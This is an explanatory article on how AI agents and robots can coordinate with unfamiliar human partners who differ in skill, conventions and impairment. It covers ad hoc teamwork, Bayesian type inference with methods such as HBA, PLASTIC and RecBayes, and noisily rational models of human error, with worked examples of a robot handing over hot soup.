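# How AI agents can work safely with people who differ in skill, norms and impairment

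## What makes an unfamiliar human partner hard to work with?

AI agents, such as household robots, self-driving cars and language models that book appointments, are systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent that works with the public has to cooperate with people it has never trained with, and those people differ a great deal. A kitchen robot might work with an expert cook who moves fast and has firm habits, a child who does things in an unexpected order, and someone whose grip is too weak to hold a full pan. If it hands each of them a pan of hot soup in the same way, it helps the cook but may scald the other two.

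The robot has to work out what sort of partner it has largely from the person's behaviour, which is ambiguous. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry. The person may think this is a sensible way to split the work, or they may be unable to lift it. A robot that mistakes inability for choice will eventually assign that person a load they cannot manage.

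### Ad hoc teamwork

Researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for working with teammates one has never met, without agreeing beforehand on how to coordinate. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the field to create an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". In their all-human example, a cyclist falls badly in a park and several strangers run to help. Nobody knows who has a phone, knows first aid or can run fast, and some of them share no language.

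They also proposed a test for comparing two agents. The tester removes a random member from a team that can do the task, puts one of the agents in the empty place and records the team's score. After doing this with both agents across many teams and tasks, the tester compares their totals. Because the test adds up scores, an agent can win while failing badly with a rare kind of teammate.

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, set out the three assumptions that define the problem:

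- No prior coordination. The agent and its teammates cannot train together or settle their roles before the task begins, though the agent may bring general knowledge about people of their kind.
- No control over teammates. The agent can influence what the others do, but it cannot change how they decide.
- At least partly shared goals. Everyone wants the common task to succeed. Teammates may have aims of their own as well, provided these do not conflict with the common one.

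An agent that cannot control its partner can still influence it usefully. Stone and a co-author studied a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers that pay out at random. The teacher knows the average payoff of all three levers. The learner doesn't, can reach only the two poorer ones, and always pulls whichever has paid best so far. The teacher cannot give instructions, but it can sacrifice some payoff by pulling a poorer lever to show the learner what that lever is worth.

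The assumption that partners share goals holds only partly for some people, such as a child who would rather play with the flour than bake.

Zero-shot coordination, a problem closely related to ad hoc teamwork, means coordinating well with an independently trained or human partner from the first encounter. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two problems in two ways. Zero-shot coordination gives the agent no time to learn about its partner as they work, which ad hoc teamwork usually allows. It also assumes that both partners were designed to work with strangers.

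The best way to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner depends on how that partner was prepared, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In one game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look alike and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who trained only among themselves will each have settled on some 1-point lever, so a new teammate must guess among nine and succeeds about 11% of the time. Two players who both prepared for strangers choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can each single out. A person in a kitchen hasn't prepared this way, so a method that works between such agents still needs testing with people.

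### Four sources of difficulty

Skill is how well a person does the task. Novices are slower, make more mistakes and overlook better plans. An agent that assumes its partner is an expert will wait for help that comes late or not at all.

People can follow different norms and conventions without doing anything badly. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate that a group has settled on, such as which side of a passage to walk on. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should act, such as not reaching across someone who is eating, and others object when someone breaks it. People often differ in both skill and custom at once. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) mentions a surgical robot whose surgeons differ in both expertise and habits. Such a robot could mistake an excellent surgeon with unfamiliar habits for a poor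 one.

An impairment is a lasting or temporary reduction in movement, perception, attention or judgement. A burnt finger or a sleepless night, for example, can impair someone for a day. Impairment limits a person's capability, which is what they are able to do, as distinct from what they want to do. It also differs from a lack of skill. A blind cook may be an expert, and practice that improves a novice's chopping may do nothing for a weak hand.

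The remaining source, unpredictability, covers three problems that call for different remedies:

- Random variation. The same person in the same situation sometimes does one thing and sometimes another. More observation helps, because it reveals how often each happens.
- Change over time. People learn, tire and change their minds. Old observations then mislead, and the agent has to give recent ones more weight.
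- Behaviour the designer never imagined. If no hypothesis available to the agent fits the person, more observation only leads it to the least bad of the wrong ones.

An unfamiliar partner's actions can have several explanations. Someone who stops halfway through chopping an onion may not know how to go on, may come from a household where another person does the chopping, may have a sore hand, or may have heard the phone ring. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, treat this ambiguity as a problem that fluent language models have not solved. An agent must still tell mistakes from deliberate departures, and lasting preferences from temporary constraints. They add that it should recognise when its reading of a person is too unreliable to act on without checking.

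### Policies, types and regret

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. A type is a hypothesis about a partner's policy. An agent can keep a list of types with a probability for each, and revise the probabilities as it watches the partner. A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or mix of partners.

Suppose that a robot and a person approach each other in a narrow passage. If both keep to their own right they pass, and the pair scores 1. If both keep left they also pass and score 1. If one keeps right and the other left, they collide and score 0. The robot can instead stop and let the person by, which costs time and scores 0.6 whichever side the person takes. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

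The robot now trains by self-play, that is, with copies of itself. Early on, the copies happen to keep right slightly more often than left. Keeping right therefore scores slightly higher, so both copies do it more, and before long they do it every time and get a perfect score of 1. Neither copy can gain by switching sides alone, so further training doesn't move them back to the left. They don't learn to stop either, because stopping scores only 0.6.

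A robot may learn to always keep right in one training run and just as easily learn to keep left in another. A robot that always keeps right will collide with every person who keeps left, however much it has practised. Treutlein and colleagues describe a similar case and note that robots from separate training runs would crash half the time. Researchers expose this problem through cross-play, which means testing an agent with artificial partners it did not train with.

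Two more measures describe how bad that is. Worst-case utility is the agent's score with the partner in the population it does worst with. Regret is the best score achievable with a partner minus the score the agent got. If nine people in ten keep right, the robot's options look like this:

| Robot's policy | Score with a person who keeps right | Score with a person who keeps left | Average score | Worst-case utility | Largest regret |
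|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep left | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop and wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Keeping right gives the robot its highest average score with this population. Stopping for everyone lowers the average by 0.3 but raises the score with the rarer partner from 0 to 0.6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a collision would be. A robot that could tell in time which side the person was taking would score 1 with everyone and would not face this trade-off.

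### Overcooked and the failure of self-play

The standard laboratory version of the kitchen is Overcooked, a video game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) simplified for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a player moves in one of four directions, stays put, or uses whatever is in front of them. There are five kitchens, including Cramped Room, where the players easily bump into each other, Coordination Ring, where they have to circulate around a central counter, and Forced Coordination, where neither can serve a dish alone. Researchers still use the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026)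 tested agents in it with 73 adults aged 19 to 72 (median 28.5).

Carroll and colleagues asked whether agents that excel with each other also do well with people. They trained some agents by self-play and others in a group that learned together. For comparison, they trained another agent with a simple model of human play, built by imitating recordings of people playing a cooking game together. The agents that trained only among themselves scored very well with one another but far worse with a second human model held back for testing.

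Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with a single agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In Coordination Ring, for instance, the self-play agents usually kept to one direction of travel and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

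Self-play had by then produced champions at Go and other competitive games, but in those games an opponent's mistake helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner's mistake leaves both players with 1.

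Clashing conventions explain only part of why agents fail with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately by self-play in each kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the agents averaged 214 points with their own copies and 96 with each other, though in Cramped Room the two scores were almost equal. The researchers then repeated the training but started practice rounds from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with its own copies, so no two agents could develop a shared convention, but their average score with each other in Coordination Ring rose to 198. Much of the original failure therefore came from agents landing in situations they had never practised. This also happens when agents play with people. When a human player leaves plates on several counters, agents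 from the 2019 work may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents through self-play but varied the kitchen layout, using a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> layouts. When paired with real people, these agents outscored agents that had trained with a range of partners in a single kitchen. This result makes the weakness of self-play look easier to fix than it did in 2019.

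Practice from more varied starting points does not prepare agents well enough for unfamiliar partners when players must exchange information. Gessler and colleagues built new game kitchens in which only one player can see which recipe to cook. Self-play agents invented signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one of these kitchens, they averaged 154 points with the partners they had trained with and −55 with unfamiliar ones. More varied practice raised the average with unfamiliar partners only to −17.

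Tests with artificial partners can mislead about how well an agent will work with people. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues tested a self-play agent that averaged 23.99 out of 25 with itself and 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same training. Its games with 20 members of a board game club averaged 9.15. They trained another agent with the colours shuffled differently for each player, so that it could not rely on private signals tied to particular colours. That agent averaged 15.75 with the same people.

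Language models can ask their partner questions, but they do not always do so. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave each of two copies of a model half of a maze map and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, did worse than when they solved the maze alone. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. Neither noticed at first, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way. OpenAI's o3 did far better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, although both could solve mazes alone. o3's opening message defined a coordinate system, stated where the route began and asked for the missing half of the map.

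## How can an agent infer what kind of partner it has?

An agent can predict behaviour it has never seen because each type on its list describes how a partner would act in every situation. For example, a robot that has only watched someone stir a pot can estimate how that person will cope with a full pan.

### From Bayesian games to stochastic Bayesian games

The economist John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in 1967 to analyse situations in which players have private information, such as how much each bidder at an auction values a painting. In a Bayesian game, a player's type determines what they want and how they act. Chance assigns the types, and each player sees only their own, but everyone knows which types are possible and how probable they are. A player can therefore estimate how likely they are to face each type of opponent. The usual solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a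 set of strategies in which every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given what the others do.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, explain why an agent with unfamiliar partners can't simply compute such an equilibrium. The agent doesn't know which types exist or how common they are. An equilibrium also assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, which people are not, and it prescribes a strategy for every player, though the designer controls only one. Some games have several equilibria, and the players may settle on one that is bad for the agent.

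Bayesian games also leave out the changing situation in which people work. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, therefore combined them with stochastic games, in which the players' actions move the world from one state to another. The result, a stochastic Bayesian game, has these parts:

- States, such as where the pan and the people are. Some states end the task.
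- Players, each with a set of possible actions.
- Types for each player. A type fixes the player's payoffs and the probability of each action after any history, meaning the states and actions so far.
- A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after the players act.
- A type distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of types.

In each round, a combination of types is drawn at random, one type for each player. The players then choose their actions at the same time, each player receives a payoff, and the world moves to its next state. If one combination has probability 1, each player keeps the same type throughout.

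A type can depend on the whole history, so it can include learning. For example, someone who is nervous for the first three handovers and confident afterwards can be a single type. The agent knows every part of the game except the other players' true types and the type distribution, so it uses its own list of types and its own probabilities instead.

### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy built a decision method on this model and called it Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). "Bellman" refers to the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation values an action as its immediate payoff plus the payoff of acting well afterwards. With a single partner, HBA works in four steps.

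The first step is to list the possible types of partner. An expert can write the list by hand, a program can generate it from a description of the task, or the agent can learn it from recordings of earlier partners. Each type θ gets a prior probability P(θ).

**2. Update the probabilities.** After a history H, the agent computes the posterior probability of each type by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | H) = P(θ) × L(H | θ) ÷ Σ<sub>θ′</sub> [P(θ′) × L(H | θ′)]

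Here L(H | θ), the likelihood, measures how well type θ predicted what the partner did. HBA's standard version multiplies together the probabilities that the type gave to each of the partner's actions:

L(H | θ) = π(b<sub>0</sub> | H<sub>0</sub>, θ) × π(b<sub>1</sub> | H<sub>1</sub>, θ) × … × π(b<sub>t−1</sub> | H<sub>t−1</sub>, θ)

In this formula, b<sub>0</sub> is the partner's first action, H<sub>0</sub> is the history before it, and π is the probability that a partner of type θ would take that action. Researchers call the result the product posterior.

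**3. Compute the expected payoff of each action.** For each of its own actions a, the agent averages over the types and over what each type might do:

E(a | H) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ | H) × Σ<sub>b</sub> π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b | H)

Q(a, b | H) is the value of the agent doing a while the partner does b. It consists of the immediate payoff u and the value of the best action in the next round:

Q(a, b | H) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s′ | s, a, b) × [u(s, a, b) + γ × max<sub>a′</sub> E(a′ | H, a, b, s′)]

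T is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later payoffs.

**4. Act.** The agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, choosing at random if several tie. It then watches what the partner does and returns to step 2.

The formulas for E and Q refer to each other, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures that grows exponentially with the number of rounds the agent looks ahead. In practice, agents either stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the branches, which limits how well they perform. In a simulated food-gathering task, the best of six human players outperformed even a version of HBA that always knew its partners' true types, partly because people could plan further ahead.

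Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA with 427 visitors to a science exhibition in 2012, aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17. Of these, 186 played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against HBA and 20 against a program that learned the person's habits from scratch. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. HBA had five hand-written player types, such as one that copies the opponent's last move, and gave more weight to recent actions.

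HBA and the other program earned about the same. But in more than 28% of HBA's games, it and the person both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other program. HBA could predict how a person would respond to cooperation before seeing much cooperation, because its types already covered that case. A few crude types were therefore enough to help real people in a very simple game, but there are many more ways to misjudge someone in a kitchen.

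### A worked example: handing over a pan of soup

Suppose a robot has to give someone a pan of hot soup. It can hand the pan over directly, which is quick, or set it down on the counter for the person to pick up when ready. The robot considers three types. (These numbers, too, are only illustrations.)

| | Expert | Novice | Weak grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Payoff of direct handover | 10 | 6 | −40 |
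| Payoff of setting the pan down | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability of hesitating when offered an object | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Before it has any evidence, the robot expects more from a direct handover:

- Direct handover: 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × (−40) = 6.5
- Setting down: 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.95

Now suppose the person hesitates when the robot offers them something. The robot multiplies each prior by the probability that a person of that type would hesitate, which gives 0.07 for the expert, 0.10 for the novice and 0.04 for the weak grip. Dividing each by their sum, 0.21, gives posteriors of about 0.33, 0.48 and 0.19. A direct handover is now worth −1.43 and setting the pan down is worth 4.81, so the robot sets it down.

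Weak grip is still the least likely of the three types, but the robot changes its action because a 19% chance of scalding someone outweighs the time a direct handover would save.

The robot can first offer a light object, such as a wooden spoon, and see how the person takes it, instead of waiting for a hesitation. Suppose the time this takes counts as a loss of 1.

| Response to the spoon | Probability | Posterior for expert, novice, weak grip | Better action with the pan | Expected payoff |
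|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hesitation | 0.79 | 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | Direct handover | 8.61 |
| Hesitation | 0.21 | 0.33, 0.48, 0.19 | Set down | 4.81 |

The robot's expected value with the test is 0.79 × 8.61 + 0.21 × 4.81 = 7.81, or 6.81 after subtracting 1 for the test. This is higher than the 6.5 it would get on average by handing the pan over straight away, so it should offer the spoon.

Choosing after seeing the test result raises the robot's expected payoff from 6.5 to 7.81. This increase of 1.31 is the test's value of information, so the robot should run the test only if doing so lowers its payoff by no more than 1.31. Learning the person's type for certain would raise the expected payoff to 8.7, so no test can be worth more than 2.2.

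HBA finds such tests without a separate rule for exploring. When it simulates a future in which the person hesitates at the spoon, it also updates its probabilities and accounts for the better choice they lead to. The later version of HBA, in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, works this way, but Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original version kept the probabilities fixed at their current values while looking ahead. With fixed probabilities, the robot would expect to hand over the pan whatever happened with the spoon, so it would value the test at 6.5 − 1 = 5.5 and never offer it.

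The test misses the fifth of people with a weak grip who take the spoon without hesitating, and the robot then hands them the pan. They make up 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all the people it meets. Without the test, the robot would hand the pan to all 5% who have a weak grip.

By the robot's calculation, a second spoon would not help them either. If a person took the first spoon smoothly but hesitated at the second, a direct handover would be worth 5.11 and setting the pan down 4.94, so the robot would still hand over the pan. This assumes that the two responses are independent for a person of a given type. Because the second test can't change the robot's action, it has no value to the robot, which stops testing after the first. A later section considers worst cases, including whether an agent should accept that 1% for the sake of a better average.

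### When the agent's predictions become correct

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, proved that HBA with the product posterior eventually predicts its partner correctly if three conditions hold:

- The partner has one fixed type throughout.
- That type is on the agent's list.
- The agent gave every type on the list a prior probability above zero.

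To state the result exactly, pick any margin of error ε, however small. After some point in the interaction, every future that can really occur satisfies

(1 − ε) × p ≤ true probability ≤ (1 + ε) × p

where p is the probability the agent gives to that future. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied repeated games without changing states. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy carried it over by treating the environment as one more player, whose actions are the changes of state.

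The handover example shows why the list of types and the priors matter. If the designer leaves weak grip off the list or gives it a prior of zero, the robot can never infer a weak grip, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. For both of the remaining types, a direct handover gives a higher reward than setting the pan down, so the robot will hand over the pan however often the person hesitates.

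Even when all three conditions hold, the agent may never learn which type its partner is. In an example from Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, two possible partners both cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5.

An agent that always cooperates will predict either type of partner perfectly but never find out which one it has. Suppose instead that the agent defects once and the partner immediately turns hostile. If the agent started with equal priors, it now assigns a probability of 5/6 to the type that turns hostile more easily. That probability will never change, because both types would behave identically from then on, so the agent will predict its partner correctly while remaining unsure of its type.

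Correct predictions are enough for many purposes, but they cover only the future that the agent's own choices lead to. A robot that has passed someone nothing heavier than a spoon may predict that person's every move and still not know whether they can hold a full pan. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent needs to learn to predict correctly, so the robot may hand over a full pan before its predictions are reliable.

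Two of the conditions are doubtful for people, because people change and some fit nothing on the list. A later section deals with both problems.

### How much the prior matters

Many researchers have given every type the same prior probability, which might seem safe if a few observations can outweigh the prior. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) tested whether the choice of prior matters in practice.

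The researchers tested HBA in 78 different games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. In each game, HBA had a list of ten possible opponent types, which included the true type whenever its opponent was one of the generated types. The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior over these types. Games lasted 100 rounds against generated opponents and 10,000 rounds against opponents that learned from HBA's behaviour.

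The prior had a lasting effect on HBA's payoffs, even though HBA often identified the other player's true type after only three to five rounds. The researchers attribute this to the opening moves, which differ with the prior. The other player responds to those moves, and the two can settle into a pattern that continues even after HBA has identified the type. In a kitchen, if a robot starts by crowding a nervous novice, the novice may keep avoiding it long after the robot has correctly identified the novice's type.

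An agent that looks further ahead can recover from such a start, because it may see a way back to a better pattern. But looking only somewhat further ahead sometimes made the prior matter more, because some types behave alike at first and differ later. An agent that looks one or two rounds ahead doesn't see the difference, so it opens the same way whatever its prior. If it looks a little further, it sees the difference and chooses its opening move based on its prior.

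Albrecht and colleagues also found that a program can set the prior to favour a chosen goal. One method gave high probability to the types with which HBA could earn the most, which fairly consistently raised HBA's payoffs compared with equal priors. Another favoured the types that would themselves earn the most when HBA played its best response, which raised the other player's payoffs, the total payoff and the fairness of the outcome. Giving most of the probability to a random half of the types had no consistent effect.

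A prior of this kind is deliberately optimistic and doesn't reflect how common each type is. That did little harm in games where the worst outcome was a score of 1 instead of 4, but it would be dangerous when handing over hot soup. The method that favours HBA's own payoffs raises the agent's best payoff with each type to the tenth power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the handover example, the best payoffs are 10, 6 and 4, so the expert would get a prior of more than 99% and weak grip about 1 in 10,000. The robot would then need to see four hesitations in a row before it set the pan down.

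Modest errors in realistic priors can also change what the robot does. If the ratio of experts to novices stays the same, setting the pan down becomes the better first choice once more than about 8% of people have a weak grip. A designer who estimated the share at 5% from young adults and sent the robot to a care home would get the first handover wrong. The designer therefore needs to know who will use the robot, as well as how each type behaves.

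### PLASTIC: learning types from earlier partners

HBA does not specify where good types come from. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues developed PLASTIC, a method that derives them from the agent's experience with earlier teammates. It has two versions.

PLASTIC–Model learns to predict how each earlier teammate acts. When it joins a new team, it estimates which of these models fits best and uses them to plan. It simulates many possible futures, choosing a model for each simulation according to that model's current probability. This approximates HBA's average over types with much less computation.

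PLASTIC–Policy is for tasks that are too complicated to simulate well, such as robot football. It learns a complete policy for working with each earlier team. With a new team, it estimates which earlier team is most similar and uses the policy it learned for that team.

Neither version uses the product posterior. A learned model is never exactly right, and if it gives zero probability to something the partner then does, Bayes' rule eliminates it for good. A poor model that guesses almost at random would survive, because it rules nothing out. PLASTIC uses a gentler rule called polynomial weights:

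new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss), where loss = 1 − the probability the model gave to the observed action

The designer sets η to 0.5 or less, so a single mistake can at most halve a model's weight. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Gentler updating also makes the robot slower to respond to warnings. With η at 0.5, after one hesitation in the handover example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.64 to the expert, 0.29 to the novice and only 0.07 to weak grip. A direct handover is still worth slightly more than setting the pan down (5.12 against 4.93), so the robot needs a second hesitation before it switches to setting the pan down, whereas with exact Bayesian updating it needed only one. Which rule is better depends on how much the designer trusts the models.

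Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC–Model in a game in which four predators try to surround a prey on a 20-by-20 grid. Students had written the predators for a class assignment, without designing them to work with PLASTIC. The agent replaced one predator in each team and had four hand-written models of possible teammates, none of them correct for these teams. Using PLASTIC–Model, the agent helped its teams catch the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when it copied the behaviour of the student's predator. Approximate models can therefore be useful, at least when some of them resemble the partner.

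In another test, the agent learned its models by watching 28 of the students' teams for 50,000 steps each and then joined a 29th. It again did better than it would have by copying the predator it replaced, though not as well as when it had also watched the 29th team beforehand. Its results improved when it watched the new teammates for just 100 steps and combined this with what it knew of the other teams. People may be harder to learn from in this way, because few households would let a robot watch for 50,000 steps before it helped and, unlike people, the students' predators followed fixed programs.

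PLASTIC–Policy did well in simulated football with seven teams from a 2013 robot football competition, but it follows the policy for the single most likely team, which would be risky in the kitchen. After one hesitation, exact Bayesian updating makes novice the most likely type, at 48%, and the best response to a novice is a direct handover. A robot that acted only on the most likely type would therefore hand over the pan despite the 19% chance of a weak grip. Weak grip would become the most likely type only after three hesitations in a row. To avoid rare but serious harm, an agent needs to weigh the payoffs under every type, as HBA and PLASTIC–Model do.

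### RecBayes: identifying partners from a partial view

HBA and PLASTIC assume that the agent sees the whole situation, and HBA and PLASTIC–Model also require the agent to see exactly what the partner does. A kitchen robot often can't see this much. The person may have their back to the camera, and the robot may see only that a knife is missing from the counter.

Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, showed that an agent can still identify its partner by asking how well each hypothesis explains what it does see. Each hypothesis k combines a team with the task that the team is doing. After taking action a and making observation z, the agent updates the probability of k in proportion to

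P(k) × Σ<sub>x,y</sub> b<sub>k</sub>(x) × T<sub>k</sub>(y | x, a) × O<sub>k</sub>(z | y, a)

Here x is the hidden state before the action and y the hidden state after it. b<sub>k</sub>(x) is the probability the agent assigns to x if k is true. T<sub>k</sub> is the probability of moving from x to y, accounting for the teammates' behaviour, and O<sub>k</sub> is the probability of observing z in state y. The sum covers everything that might have happened out of sight. For example, if the knife is gone, the hypothesis that the person is chopping vegetables becomes more probable relative to the hypothesis that they are washing up.

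Someone had to write out T<sub>k</sub> and O<sub>k</sub> by hand for every hypothesis, which limited the method to small problems with at most 4,831 states. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *RecBayes*, replaced these hand-written models with a neural network. Their method has three stages:

1. The agent practises with each known combination of team and task. It learns a policy for each one and records its own actions and observations.
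2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, learns from these recordings to tell which combination produced them.
3. With a new team, the network reads the agent's observations as they come in and gives a probability for each known combination. The agent mixes its policies in those proportions.

The agent does not need to see its teammates' actions or the full state at any stage. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in a food-gathering game and a predator game with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself. The teams used three different strategies, and the tasks differed in the direction from which each member had to approach a target. By the end of each game, the network had identified the correct combination of strategy and task.

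The table shows the average number of steps to finish on the larger, 10-by-10 grids. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two learning algorithms.

| Game and what the agent had to identify | Original teammate | Agent told the team and task | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gathering, team and task | 10.3 | 26.7 / 18.8 | 37.4 / 35.5 | 339.0 |
| Predators, team only | 42.2 | 31.8 / 20.2 | 32.7 / 18.8 | 271.1 |
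| Predators, task only | 12.1 | 17.5 / 16.3 | 78.7 / 59.4 | 457.7 |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe most of their results as near optimal, meaning above 0.90 on a scale where random actions score 0 and the original teammate scores 1. This scale is generous because random actions are so slow. In the food-gathering game, RecBayes scores 0.92 while taking more than three times as long as the original teammate. When the agent had to work out only the team, it did about as well as an agent that knew the team from the start. It did worst when it had to work out the task, which the researchers attribute to wrong moves made early, while it was still unsure.

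Mixing policies by probability also carries a risk that doesn't show up in these games, where a wrong move only wastes time. In the handover example, after one hesitation, the expert and novice types have a combined probability of 0.81, and the policy for each is to hand the pan over directly. A robot that mixed its policies this way would hand over the pan 81% of the time, while HBA, with the same probabilities, would always set it down. RecBayes's way of identifying partners doesn't depend on this mixing rule, so a designer could use its probabilities to calculate expected payoffs instead.

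All of RecBayes's teammates were computer programs, drawn from combinations it had practised with. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that people do not fit a short list of known types. Recording enough human partners to train the network would also raise privacy and consent questions, particularly where the robot is meant to learn to recognise an impairment.

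## How can an agent model differences in skill and the mistakes people make?

In the soup example, the robot was given the probability that an expert, a novice and someone with a weak grip would each hesitate. A real robot needs such probabilities for every action in every situation. No designer can write them all down, so the robot needs a general rule for predicting the mistakes a person of a given skill is likely to make.

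### The noisily rational model

The most common rule is Boltzmann rationality, or the noisily rational model, which builds on work that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this rule people usually choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones, and a mistake is less likely the more it costs. The probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ<sub>a′</sub> exp(β × Q(s, a′))

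Q(s, a) is the value to the person of taking action a in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably they choose the best action. At β = 0 they choose completely at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose someone fetching plates can walk round either side of a table. The short way is worth 10 to them and the long way 8.

| β | Probability of the short way | Probability of the long way |
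|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

An agent can treat several values of β as types, from novice to expert, and update the probability of each type by Bayes' rule. If the agent knows the payoffs in a task, it can predict how people will act in a kitchen where it has never watched anyone work. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β.

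To measure β, researchers can give a person a known goal and find the value that best fits what they do. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tried this with seven people aged 21 to 58. The participants steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. When they steered, a fitted β helped the program work out their goals better than a default of 1 did. When they compared routes, they made few errors, and fitting β mattered less. The same person therefore needs a different β for different tasks.

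Simulations from the same work suggest that when novices err often, a robot can learn more about what they want by asking a well-chosen question about which of two options they prefer than by watching them do the task. This is because much of what they do is uninformative. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) splits β differently, using one value for choosing a plan and another for carrying it out, so it can describe a cook who plans well but chops clumsily.

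The model is least believable for dangerous mistakes. Suppose picking up a hot pan by its bare handle is worth 50 less than using a cloth. Even at β = 0.1, where the person takes the long way round the table almost half the time, the model puts the chance that they grab the bare handle at only 0.7%. But someone who doesn't know the handle is hot will probably grab it. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person could follow the Boltzmann rule perfectly only if they estimated the value of every action perfectly. The rule therefore describes someone who knows the value of every action but chooses carelessly, and most novices aren't like that.

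### Mistakes that repeat

The model also treats each error as independent of the ones before it. Suppose the person walks the long way round the table ten times in a row. At β = 1 this has a probability of 0.119<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 in ten billion. At β = 0 it is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that began by giving these two values equal probability will now be almost certain that β is 0, so it will expect the person to go each way half the time. But the person has gone the long way every time, perhaps because they think a chair blocks the other side, and will very likely do so again.

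No β of zero or more can describe a bad habit, because it never makes a mistake more probable than the right choice. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it when language models learn from human ratings, on the grounds that a fixed β treats systematic bias as uniform noise. With a varying β, an agent could learn that someone is unreliable at the table, but not that they always go the long way.

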